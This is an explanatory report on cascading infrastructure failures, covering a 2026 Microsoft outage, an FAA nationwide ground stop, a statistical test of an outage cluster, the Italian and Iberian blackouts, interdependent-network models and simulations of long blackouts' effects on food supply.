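Restarting servers doesn't help much at this point. If engineers restart 10 when 20 are working, the 30 servers receive 233 requests each and freeze again. At least 88 servers have to be working at once to meet this demand, and only 86 are available. Engineers therefore have to turn some users away, return the servers under maintenance to service or remove the defect.

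The real failure followed a similar course. Nearly 14 per cent of gateway capacity was out of service beforehand, and more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive within two hours of the first alert. Microsoft's engineers took about three hours to establish that the servers were overloaded because others had dropped out, not because usage had risen. Servers they returned to service froze again when traffic reached them. Microsoft had divided its equipment into separate units to contain this kind of failure, but another fault, which the preliminary report did not explain, let the failure spread between regions.

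Refusing less than 2 per cent of the traffic at the start could have prevented the collapse in the example. The 86 servers can handle 6,880 requests a second, so turning away 120 a second would have kept all of them running. But the operators believe that each server can handle 100 requests a second, and a safeguard set to that figure would act too late. A safer system would limit traffic whenever servers begin to freeze, whatever their rated capacity. Even then, refused programs often try again immediately, which adds to the load unless the system makes them wait.

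The outage supports the second of the five steps, in which one fault stops many services. Besides email and Teams, it affected document storage, the Defender security tools and Intune, which companies use to manage staff devices. Some customers therefore lost tools they might have needed to deal with another problem. But the effects came mostly from losing Microsoft's own services, and there is little evidence so far that they spread much further.

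### More than four hours without departures

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, about 28 hours after the Microsoft failure began, a network that American air traffic controllers rely on became unstable. The problem reached 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. As a precaution, the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off (FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*). Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. The ground stop was the longest nationwide one since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*.

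The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, attributes nearly 10,000 cancellations to the stop and its aftermath.

L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had been installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Routers direct data between parts of a network. According to the FAA's early findings, about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds came from that site and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. A modern commercial network could easily handle that rate, but it overwhelmed the FAA's old equipment. The network recovered once L3Harris had blocked both sites.

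L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible, and that moving a circuit from copper wire to optical fibre had made the problem worse. The result was a "flooding" of messages. The company has asked a router manufacturer to change its software. The FAA had traced the flood to routers made by Juniper, but Juniper's owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, told Burke that its device "did not fail" and worked as L3Harris had configured it, and that the requested software change was for another manufacturer's router.

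FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that the preliminary cause was a "bad installation" (ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026)). A fault in the main fibre line had prevented the new router from configuring itself properly. Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) adds that the installation went ahead despite the fault. The next day the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed L3Harris for a wrong configuration and poor network monitoring, and his department asked its inspector general to investigate the company (ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026)). L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had withheld test logs.

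These accounts mostly agree on how the failure happened and differ mainly over who should have prevented it. Each account favours the organisation that gave it. Investigators had made no final determination as of 1 December, according to an unnamed person who spoke to the Washington Post (cited in EconoTimes, *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026).

If L3Harris is right about incompatible routers, the failure weakens the case for using diverse equipment. Different equipment is less likely to share a defect, but it creates more combinations to test, especially while an organisation is replacing old equipment with new. The FAA could still gain some protection by finding the part of the problem that other routers shared. It switched off the function involved on more than 60 other Juniper routers and stopped installing new ones.

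The trouble spread from two sites to most of the country, and engineers needed hours to find the source. In 2009 a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, had misconfigured a single router, delaying 820 flights. But the ground stop also shows why such a failure need not kill many people. Unlike staff in a hospital's intensive care unit, controllers could halt operations by keeping aircraft on the ground until the network was reliable again, which turned a possible safety problem into a very expensive delay.

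### Was the cluster more than a coincidence?

Many people found it suspicious that two of these failures happened in two days, and seven in six days. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had no evidence that the outages were linked to each other or to an attacker. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, put the chance that they were not a cyberattack at 98 per cent (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*).

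The known causes support the officials' account. A defect in Microsoft's email gateways does not explain a flood from a router in Arkansas or inconsistent data at Workday. At least one knock-on effect was possible. U.S. Bank warned that payments involving another bank might be delayed, although its own systems worked. This suggests that one bank's problems could affect another bank's customers, but it does not connect the problems at banks to those at airlines.

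The timing can provide a separate test. If outages are independent and happen at a steady average rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. With λ outages a year, the expected number in six days is μ = 6λ/365, and the probability of k or more is

1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

If failures as large as those at Microsoft and the FAA happen four times a year across the world, then μ is about 0.066, and the chance of two or more in a particular six-day period is about 0.2 per cent. The relevant probability is that some six-day period in the year contains two, because people picked out 12 to 17 November because of the outages and would have noticed a similar cluster in March. That probability is about 21 per cent, so coincidences like this should happen roughly once every five years.

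Counting all seven incidents changes the result a great deal. The rates in this table are also assumptions, and the last column uses a standard approximation in which the six days can begin at any time.

| Incidents in six days | Assumed number a year | Chance in one chosen period | Chance somewhere in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 4 | 0.2% | 21% |
| 7 or more | 50 | 0.002% | 0.8% |
| 7 or more | 100 | 0.2% | 33% |
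| 7 or more | 150 | 1.3% | 92% |

Seven incidents in six days would be strong evidence against independence if there were 50 a year, but such a cluster would be almost certain if there were 150. The right rate depends on which incidents count. If the list includes a few hours of delayed payments at JPMorgan, the yearly count must also include every comparable delay at any other large bank, airline or government agency, and most such delays get little attention. After the Microsoft and FAA failures, however, journalists were looking for outages and may have reported incidents they would have ignored a month earlier. Comparing the resulting long list with a rate based only on famous failures would be a mistake.

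The list also leaves out an intrusion at Optimizely, a company that helps websites test changes. On 16 November an intruder added malicious code to some customers' projects. This affected fewer than 5 per cent of Optimizely's customers, and nothing major stopped working, so leaving it out seems reasonable. But someone looking for signs of an attack might include it and leave out the NSA's maintenance.

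Using the rarity of one event causes a similar error. The ground stop was the second nationwide one since September 2001, according to *The US grounded all domestic flights for four hours* (Udinmwen, 2026). Two in 25 years gives about a one in 760 chance of a stop in any six days. But a failure of the card networks or a large mobile network that week would have seemed just as remarkable, so the calculation has to include those possibilities.

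John Herrman of *New York* magazine called the cluster a "lumpy coincidence" but expected such outages to become routine (Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*). The numbers are consistent with coincidence, but they don't rule out something that raised the outage rate for everyone that month.

The outages would also have done more harm if the two largest had overlapped. Microsoft's ended about four hours before the FAA's began, so airlines that use Microsoft for email could use it while rearranging flights. Independent failures will sometimes overlap, and one may then make another harder to repair.

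### Did a rush of security patches raise the outage rate?

Organisations can fail together without sharing any equipment if something makes them all change their systems at once. Companies are now rushing to install patches (corrections to software) for AI-discovered flaws before attackers exploit them. The Associated Press said this rush might cause new glitches. The *Washington Sun* reported that people from Wall Street and the NSA had told Congress that such patches caused the outages. A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were trying to install "more than the system was designed for", as quoted by Tangermann.

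The effect could be large even if each patch is fairly safe. Suppose there are normally 50 notable outages a year, and security patches cause ten of them. If organisations install three times as many patches with the same care, patches cause 30 outages and the total rises to 70. If haste also doubles the share of patches that fail, patches cause 60 outages and the total reaches 100. In the earlier table, going from 50 to 100 outages a year raises the chance of seven outages in six days from 0.8 per cent to 33 per cent. This could happen even if every organisation installed different patches.

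The evidence that it happened in November is much weaker. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026) found that the *Washington Sun*'s claim rested on three anonymous sources and that explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it. Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026) and Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) also covered the patch explanation, though Forlini attributed only some of the outages to it.

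On 24 November a named source, Bank of America's chief executive Brian Moynihan, blamed recent banking glitches on security patching in response to AI (Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). He is well placed to know what happened at Bank of America, but less so at JPMorgan. Urgent security work also makes a bank look better than poor testing or neglected equipment would.

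The individual incidents fit the hypothesis unevenly:

- **Microsoft** fits poorly. The July update was a fix, but nothing in Microsoft's account indicates that it answered a flaw found by AI, and the company had released it slowly. The planned maintenance could have included security patching, in which case patches might have contributed by taking servers out of service. Microsoft's explanation does not establish that.
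- **The FAA** does not fit. L3Harris was replacing network equipment. Mullin's remark that organisations were putting new technology on top of very old systems describes this case better than a flood of patches does.
- **Workday** does not fit either, on its own account, since the problem began in its disaster-recovery systems.
- **JPMorgan** and **the NSA** are uncertain. A patch can introduce a software bug, and planned maintenance often includes patches, so their explanations are less contradictory than Crosscheck suggests. They do not confirm the hypothesis.
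- **Apple** is uncertain because an undescribed update could have been a security patch or something else. For **United**, "system outage" describes what happened and leaves the cause open.

Patches for AI-discovered flaws may have caused as many as four of the seven outages, but none of these cases is confirmed. The two largest failures seem to have other causes. The hypothesis is more plausible for the many small glitches at banks than for the outages that made the week well known.

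With better records, investigators could settle the matter fairly easily. For each outage, they would need to know whether somebody had changed the system shortly before, whether the change was a security patch, how the flaw was found and how long the organisation had tested the fix. They would also need the number of patches that caused no trouble. If organisations install twice as many patches and twice as many cause outages, each patch is as safe as before. If failures rise faster than patches, haste is a likely reason.

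Comparing organisations would also help. If the hypothesis is right, those that shortened their testing in 2026 should have had more outages than similar ones that did not, and the extra outages should have come soon after patches. Counting outages alone can reveal only a large change. If the normal rate is 50 a year, random variation has a standard deviation of about seven, so a rise to 100 would be obvious within a year, but a rise to 60 could easily be chance.

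Companies have much of this information, but it is hard for outsiders to get. Even Microsoft's preliminary report on an outage that affected millions of accounts was at first available only to customers' system administrators. Any public count would also have to use the same threshold before and after AI tools became common. Otherwise, a rise in the count could reflect more press interest rather than more failures.

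## Power grids and communication networks that need each other: Italy in 2003 and Iberia in 2025

The engineers who repaired the November outages had electricity, but in a blackout the people restoring power may lose the networks they need. Phone masts, data centres and internet exchanges run on electricity from the grid. Grid operators use communication networks to read measurements from hundreds of substations, the sites where power lines meet, and to work the switches there remotely. A blackout that outlasts the networks' batteries can therefore slow its own repair, which is the fourth of the five steps.

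### Italy, 28 September 2003

At 3:01 a.m. electricity jumped from a heavily loaded Swiss power line to a tree, and the line switched itself off. UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), by the association of continental Europe's grid operators, describes what followed. The power took other routes and overloaded a second Swiss line, which could carry the extra load for only about 15 minutes, a limit the Swiss operators did not know about. Ten minutes after the first failure they telephoned Rome to ask Italy to import slightly less. The reduction took another ten minutes and was too small. At 3:25 the second line, probably sagging from the heat, also discharged into a tree, and within about 12 seconds Italy's remaining links with the European network disconnected.

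Italy had been importing about a quarter of its electricity. Automatic systems cut off some customers to reduce demand, but one power station after another shut down to protect its machinery, and the Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation.

Communication networks began to fail about three hours later. At 6:31 a telecom network that carried the grid's control signals stopped working, probably because its backup power had run out. The control centre in Rome received no data on the state of the grid around Florence and north of Rome until 13:17, and for part of the morning it received none from the Naples and Palermo areas either. Managers sent crews to the substations and gave them instructions by telephone. UCTE concluded that the first loss of data had little effect on the restoration time, but that the later losses complicated work in the centre and south. The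 last customers got their power back after 18 hours and 12 minutes.

Italy is therefore real but modest evidence for the fourth step. Many researchers know a more dramatic version of the blackout from a paper in *Nature*. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) says that the shutdown of power stations disabled internet nodes, which "in turn caused further breakdown of power stations". The source it cites for this, *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008), claims only that communication failures hampered the restoration. UCTE's timings support the weaker claim, since the grid had already collapsed when the control signals failed.

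### Two networks that bring each other down

The mistake about Italy does not make the *Nature* model wrong, because its main results are mathematical. It has two networks with equal numbers of nodes. Network A could be power stations and network B the computers that control them. Within each network, links join the nodes at random, with an average of k links per node. Every node also needs one particular partner in the other network. A failure then spreads as follows:

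1. Some accident destroys a random share of the nodes in A, leaving a share p. The partners of the destroyed nodes fail as well.
2. The damage cuts some surviving nodes in A off from the main cluster, the large connected group that spans the network. The model counts these nodes as failed, so their partners in B fail too.
3. Those losses cut off further nodes in B, which bring down their partners in A.
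4. The failures pass back and forth until a round causes no new ones.

The share of nodes still working at the end, P, follows from a short argument. A node that survives the accident needs a link to at least one other working node in its own network. It has k links on average and a share P of all nodes work, so on average kP of its links lead to working nodes. Because the links are random, the number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability that it is zero is e^(−kP). The node therefore passes the test with probability 1 − e^(−kP). Its partner has to pass the same test in the other network. The wiring of the two networks is unrelated, so the probabilities multiply:

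P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

This is the equal-networks case of the solution that Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) derive by a longer route in a preprint of the same title. Nodes in a single network don't depend on partners in another network, so the equation has no square: P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

That small difference changes how the system fails. When P is small, 1 − e^(−kP) is very close to kP. The single network's equation becomes P ≈ pkP, which permits a tiny working cluster when pk is slightly above 1. As the damage increases, the cluster shrinks smoothly to zero at p = 1/k. For the pair, the equation becomes P ≈ pk²P². If P is tiny, the right-hand side is far smaller than P, so a tiny cluster cannot sustain itself, and the pair must have either a large working cluster or none. The large cluster disappears at p = 2.4554/k, when P is still 1.2564/k.

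When nodes have an average of four links each, a single network breaks into small fragments once 75 per cent of its nodes are removed. A pair of interdependent networks collapses after losing about 39 per cent, when the share of nodes in the largest working cluster drops from 31 per cent to zero.

| Nodes lost in the accident | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
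| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | 0 |
| 70% | 9% | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |

An operator would see little sign of danger at losses of up to 30 per cent. The collapse can also look as if it is ending. If the accident destroys 39 per cent of the nodes, 61 per cent remain at first, then 54, 45, 41 and 39 per cent in successive stages. The losses keep shrinking until the working share falls below about 31 per cent, then grow again until nothing survives.

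Buldyrev and colleagues also found that coupled networks with a few big hubs, the nodes with exceptionally many links, were more fragile than coupled networks whose nodes all had similar numbers of links. The opposite is true of a single network, where hubs help it survive random damage because they hold it together. In a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two links and is easy to cut off.

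### Where real grids differ from the model

In the model, a power station fails because it has lost its connection to the main cluster. In a real grid, failures also depend on how electricity flows. UCTE explains that power spreads over all available routes according to their electrical resistance, regardless of what anyone has contracted to buy. When a line fails, its load moves at once to the others, so another line can overload and fail while its connections are intact, as the second Swiss line did.

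A part of the grid that loses its connection can also survive if its power stations can match its demand. In May 1993, most of the Italian grid separated from Europe after a similar series of line failures and lost 4,100 megawatts of imports. Operators' automatic systems shed enough demand to stabilise it. In the *Nature* model, the separated part would have failed in both 1993 and 2003.

In *SPARC*, Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) mapped 20,085 European substations and the buildings that house internet exchanges, where networks pass traffic to one another. They then simulated the loss of the 5 per cent of substations most central to the grid. This directly cut power to only 0.1 per cent of the exchanges' sites, but once the grid split into islands, between 9 and 52 per cent were without power, depending on the rule used to decide which islands survived. Narrowing that range would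 require data on generation and demand in each island at the moment of the split, not just a count of links.

Two years before the *Nature* paper, Rosato and colleagues used simplified power-flow equations to model Italy's high-voltage grid, with 310 nodes and 361 connections. They removed lines and calculated how much power each place could still get. If supply fell below a threshold, nearby nodes of the Italian research internet switched off. Faults in the grid had a disproportionate effect on the research internet even when the coupling was moderate. However, the model covered only the grid's effect on the research internet, which does not control the grid, so the study does not show whether failures would return to the power stations.

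The assumption that every node needs a partner matters just as much. Many power stations can run for a while without instructions, and many communication sites have batteries. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, treats abrupt collapse as typical of interdependent networks and gradual collapse as typical of isolated ones, but there is a range between them. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, found that weakening the coupling between networks makes the collapse gradual. *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites their paper.

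A small change to the equation shows why. Suppose that only a share q of nodes need their partners, and that the accident destroys both members of each pair it hits. Then

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))(1 − qe^(−kP))

With q = 1 this is the original model, and with q = 0 it describes a single network. The collapse is abrupt only if q is above one third. If one node in five needs its partner (q = 0.2) and k is 4, the working cluster shrinks gradually and disappears when 69 per cent of nodes are lost. That is much closer to the 75 per cent for a single network than to the 39 per cent for a fully dependent pair. The exact dividing line depends on the assumptions, but the danger clearly comes from strong dependence, which operators can reduce.

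Neither equation includes batteries. While a phone mast's batteries last, it does not need the grid, so q is close to zero. As they run down, q rises, and two networks that were almost independent may become tightly coupled within hours.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Europe's next blackout on this scale hit Spain and Portugal at 12:33 p.m. on Monday, 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association that now represents Europe's grid operators, had to set up an expert panel to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel had 49 members, including regulators, and its two leaders came from grid operators the blackout had not affected.

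ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the 2025 Iberian blackout, the first in Europe in which excessive voltage spread the failure. Voltage rises when equipment on the grid absorbs too little reactive power, the part of the energy in alternating current that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines push voltage even higher. Shortly before the blackout, operators had damped unstable swings in the flow of power with measures that left some lines carrying less power.

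Several protections against high voltage were weak at the same time. Many wind and solar plants had fixed settings that did not adjust to voltage, and some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to connect them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, whereas Portugal allowed 420. The higher limit left little room before generators disconnected to protect themselves.

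Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
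| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Iberian grid collapses completely |

The last timestamp comes from Modern Power Systems. By this timeline, 27 seconds passed between the first large loss and the collapse, far too little time for anyone to intervene. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when there is too little power, operated but could not stop a failure caused by high voltage.

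*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's conclusion that even much more inertia would not have kept Iberia's grid synchronised with Europe's. Inertia is the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators. Solar panels lack it, and some commentators blamed the blackout on a shortage of it. UKERC also rejects the claim that there was simply too much renewable energy. The fixed settings at many renewable plants did contribute, but engineers can change those without removing the plants.

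### Phones fail as the batteries run down

Communication networks deteriorated over several hours. In Portugal, fewer than 0.1 per cent of mobile users normally had no service. Two hours after the power collapse the share was above 10 per cent, and that evening it passed one in three (GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience*). In the worst areas it exceeded 60 per cent. In Spain, smaller masts began to fail within 30 minutes, and at the peak more than half of users in some regions had no signal (TelecomLead's *Power supply now the decisive battleground for mobile network resilience*). Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* puts the worst moment at 18:00 UTC, about seven and a half hours after the power failed.

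Battery life explains when the networks failed. Batteries at Portuguese masts last between two and eight hours, and only masts considered critical have backup generators, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. The network failures also made it harder to call for help. Portugal's communications regulator found that access to the emergency number 112 was "severely restricted" from fixed lines, although calls still went through wherever at least one mobile network was working (Lusa (2025)).

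Data centres stayed on because they had larger backup supplies. Shreedhar and colleagues report that traffic at four major Iberian internet exchanges still fell by 33 to 70 per cent. This was probably because homes and offices had no power for their own equipment. The disruption also reached networks in Morocco and Angola that send traffic through Iberia, which supports the third step, in which a failure spreads beyond the original system.

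The industry standard requires data centres to have enough fuel for 12 hours, but restoring the Spanish grid took about 16. A Spanish centre that had only the required fuel and could not get more would have shut down about four hours before the grid was restored. In a longer blackout, fuel delivery would have become the main problem.

### Starting a grid from nothing

A dead grid is hard to restart because most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. In a process called a black start, operators begin with the few stations that can start alone, usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines. They send power along a line to a larger station so that it can start too, and connect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand equal. Connecting too many customers at once would lower the frequency, while long lines with hardly any customers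 can develop dangerously high voltages. This process creates several small islands of working grid, which operators can join only when their alternating currents are in step.

In 2003 Italy planned to restart its grid from 24 such stations, but UCTE found that some had trouble starting. Operators could have started faster if more of the larger power stations had kept running on their own output after the collapse, but few had. Half of the demand had returned after six and a half hours, and 99 per cent after 15.

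In 2025 Spain could draw on its neighbours as well as its hydroelectric plants. Operators restored a line from France at 12:44, about 11 minutes after the collapse, and the link with Morocco at 13:04. Eight islands were working in Spain by 15:30, though some first attempts had failed and some lines repeatedly switched off again (Power Peak Digest).

Portugal had two power stations that could start without electricity from the grid, and both failed at first. They succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, according to ENTSO-E (2025), and a line from Spain sped up restoration from 18:36. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. By 07:00 Spain had restored 99.95 per cent of demand, according to Red Eléctrica (2025). As with Maersk, outside help mattered, and it was available because the rest of Europe's grid had kept running.

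The Wikipedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* attributes at least seven deaths in Spain to the blackout. Six people died in Galicia, where carbon monoxide, probably from a faulty generator, killed three members of one family. The seventh died in a house fire in Madrid. Such counts can miss people who died because help or treatment came late, but nothing suggests a toll near the threshold for a global catastrophe.

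### How the model's predictions fared

The Iberian blackout supports the prediction that power failures spread to communications and the warning that a system can seem healthy shortly before it collapses. But the collapse was abrupt for a different reason than in the model. It happened inside the power grid within seconds, while the phone networks still had battery power. A single network can collapse suddenly because of its own physics, so a sudden blackout is not evidence that failures passed between two networks.

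The model overestimated how much damage a grid can take. The three large losses before the collapse came to 2,010 megawatts, about 8 per cent of the 25,638 megawatts of Spanish demand that Digital Substation reports. That is far below the model's 39 per cent, although the model counts nodes rather than megawatts.

Neither blackout supports the model's most distinctive prediction, that failed communications bring down more power stations. In Italy, failed communications hindered the restart. The Iberian panel listed communication among the things to improve for future restarts, which suggests that the same weakness remains. Communication failures seem to affect how long a blackout lasts more than how far it spreads.

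### Longer backup and separate supplies

Spain planned to approve a decree by the end of 2026 requiring large mobile operators to keep service running for at least four hours in a blackout (Slashdot's *Spain To Require Carriers To Keep Mobile Networks Live During Power Outages*, quoting Reuters). Such a rule would have kept many more people connected on the first afternoon of the 2025 blackout. But four hours after the collapse, Portugal had started only one of its two black-start stations, and phone failures had not yet peaked.

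Backup sites help only if they have a different source of power. Shreedhar and colleagues found that 16 per cent of the substations feeding Europe's exchange buildings, those shared most widely, supply half of the exchanges' sites. When they withdrew routes from an experimental network to imitate failed sites, most traffic moved to places nearby, which often use the same grid. In a simulated blackout of four metropolitan areas, up to 40 per cent of the monitored addresses in one area switched first to another area in the blackout.

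Protecting a few well-chosen places could therefore prevent many outages. In a simulated attack on ten substations, 167 exchange sites lost power. Strengthening the best set of ten substations beforehand reduced that to 47, while strengthening ten chosen by the best standard method reduced it to 80. Which substations to strengthen depends on whether the operator expects an attack or a spreading grid failure. Stronger substations would do little to help a phone mast whose battery lasts two hours.

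## What a very long outage would do

Spain and Portugal had their electricity back within a day. In the fifth step of the argument, an outage threatens lives across the world, which would require it to last for weeks or months. No outage on that scale has happened, so the evidence comes from experts' scenarios, simulations and long outages in much smaller places.

### Three scenarios from the UN report

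*When digital systems fail*, which ITU and its partners published in May 2026, centres on three scenarios meant to help governments prepare rather than to predict events. Experts in telecommunications, space weather, cybersecurity and disaster response developed the scenarios together, with help from Sciences Po students, drawing on research and past disasters. The timings and percentages are illustrative, and the report gives no probability for any complete chain of events.

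ITU's report deals mainly with accidents and natural hazards because cyberattacks already get much more attention. ITU calls a large, spreading failure a "digital pandemic", though the term suggests a computer virus.

The gravest scenario is a repeat of the Carrington Event of September 1859, a solar storm (a burst of energy and charged particles from the sun) that gave telegraph operators electric shocks and set some of their offices alight. The modern version runs as follows:

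1. Forecasters see the storm coming 16 to 20 hours ahead. Three power companies reduce the load on their transformers and airlines start grounding polar flights, but most organisations do nothing.
2. Two hours after the storm arrives, satellite navigation becomes unreliable. Aircraft and ships slow down. Banks use time signals from satellites to put transactions in order, so their systems begin rejecting payments.
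3. Between four and eight hours in, the storm drives electric currents through the power grid that can wreck transformers. Blackouts move with the storm, and data centres start to run out of backup power.
4. Over the next three days, staff fall back on manual procedures and find that these don't work on such a scale.
5. The outage then lasts for months, because a replacement transformer normally takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and nobody keeps a strategic reserve.

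The other two scenarios are milder. In one, a data-centre failure during a heatwave cuts hospitals off from a shared patient-data system for 31 hours, and emergency crews take 34 per cent longer to respond. On the sixth day, the authorities cannot send a public alert by phone because the alert system and many phone masts have also failed. In the other, an eruption cuts several undersea cables at a busy crossing point, and the nearest available repair ship is nine days away. Satellites can carry only about 8 per cent of normal traffic. Port operations slow by 60 per cent, rural doctors lose their patients' records, and the region relies on radio and paper for weeks.

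ITU gives no death toll for the heatwave, the broken cables or the solar storm. The first two would be serious emergencies, but the electricity mostly stays on and the worst is over within weeks. Only the solar storm seems capable of reaching the fifth step, by damaging the power grid. But it would hit power lines and satellites directly, whoever supplied them, so it is poor evidence about shared software or cloud providers.

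### The odds of an extreme solar storm

Estimates of the chance of a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 range from under 2 per cent to about 12 per cent for the next decade, according to ITU. If the risk is the same every year, 2 per cent a decade means about one such storm every 500 years and an 18 per cent chance of one within a century. At 12 per cent a decade, there would be about one every 80 years and a 72 per cent chance within a century. A storm of similar strength narrowly missed the Earth in 2012. The insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated in 2013 that a direct hit would cost North America between $0.6 trillion and $2.6 trillion.

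A storm of that size would not necessarily cause a blackout lasting months. In 1989 a weaker one cut off power to six million people in Quebec, but only for nine hours. The length of the blackout would depend on how many transformers burn out. If the grid shuts down before its equipment is damaged, operators face a difficult restart like Spain's, but if hundreds of transformers are beyond repair, they have to wait for factories to build new ones. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how severe the effects would be. If, purely for illustration, one extreme storm in five destroyed enough transformers to cause a blackout of months, the chance of such a blackout would be between 0.4 and 2.4 per cent a decade.

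### A simulated food shortage

Herwix, Tieman and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens When the Machines Stop?*, simulated the American food supply during long blackouts to find out whether digitalisation makes the shortage worse. Herwix's doctoral thesis, *Toward a Responsible Design Science Research Ecosystem for the Digital Age* (2024), reprints the study in full and describes how the model works. Orders pass from consumers to shops, distributors, food processors and finally farms, and food travels the other way. Each stage has a limited capacity, which falls when it loses electricity, fuel, the internet, transport or workers. The model separates the effects on people, ordinary machinery and digital equipment, so the researchers could increase the importance of digital equipment without changing the rest.

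Researchers compared two hypothetical attacks. In one, malicious code shuts down 90 per cent of the US grid, which needs at least 14 to 45 days to recover. In the other, an enemy explodes two nuclear weapons 160 kilometres above the country's coasts. The resulting electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that destroys electronics, disables 60 per cent of the grid, the fuel supply and the internet. The grid then needs at least 60 to 530 days to recover.

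The researchers simulated each attack at today's estimated level of digitalisation and at a higher level they thought plausible within a decade. On farms, for example, digital equipment accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the possible disruption at today's level and 50 to 90 per cent at the higher one. The results below are averages over 2,000 runs, each using values drawn at random from such ranges. The last column shows the total shortage divided equally among 330 million Americans.

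| Attack | Digitalisation | Most people without food at one time | Total shortage in person-days | Days of food lost per American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Today's | 137 million | 3 billion | 9 |
| Cyberattack | Higher | 183 million | 4 billion | 12 |
| Nuclear pulse | Today's | 172 million | 35 billion | 106 |
| Nuclear pulse | Higher | 189 million | 44 billion | 133 |

The model measures missing food and converts it into a number of people with no food. If everyone received half their usual food, it would count half the population as having none. At the worst point of the cyberattack, 42 per cent of Americans have no food by this measure, so equal sharing would give everyone 58 per cent of their normal diet. Most healthy adults could survive that for a few weeks. The peak shortage is only a quarter higher in the pulse than in the cyberattack, but the total shortage is almost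 twelve times as large, mainly because it lasts much longer.

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024), a later, peer-reviewed study by an overlapping team, reached a similar conclusion. It found that if the grid recovered within weeks or a few months, there would probably still be enough calories for everyone, provided people shared food fairly, but a year-long recovery could bring famine. The team found that its model predicted the effects of Venezuela's 2019 blackouts well, but those blackouts lasted days rather than months, so this result is weaker evidence about a year without power.

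The original study has several weaknesses. The researchers assumed that each stage depended more on digital equipment in the highly digitalised case, so the simulation was almost certain to produce a larger shortage. The simulation does add an estimate of how much larger, but that estimate depends on 56 values for the effects of disruption, which the researchers mostly had to judge for themselves. Nobody in the model dies of hunger, although its figures for the pulse imply that each person affected goes without food for an average of 203 days. The model also has no separate water supply. People can live for weeks without food but only for days without water, so the failure of water pumps might kill people sooner than a food shortage would.

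### Seven ways to reduce the danger

Herwix and colleagues proposed seven remedies:

1. Divide networks into parts that can run on their own, such as small local power grids.
2. Prepare other means of communication and sources of power, such as radio networks and hybrid cars that can supply electricity.
3. Stockpile spare parts, including standard computer parts for industrial control systems.
4. Try out many technologies on a small scale, so that they do not all share one weakness.
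5. Pay outsiders to find flaws in test copies of critical systems.
6. Offer financial incentives such as resilience bonds, a form of disaster insurance that costs less for owners who reduce their risk.
7. Require companies by law to share resources in an extreme disaster, much as phone networks already carry emergency calls from people who are not their customers.

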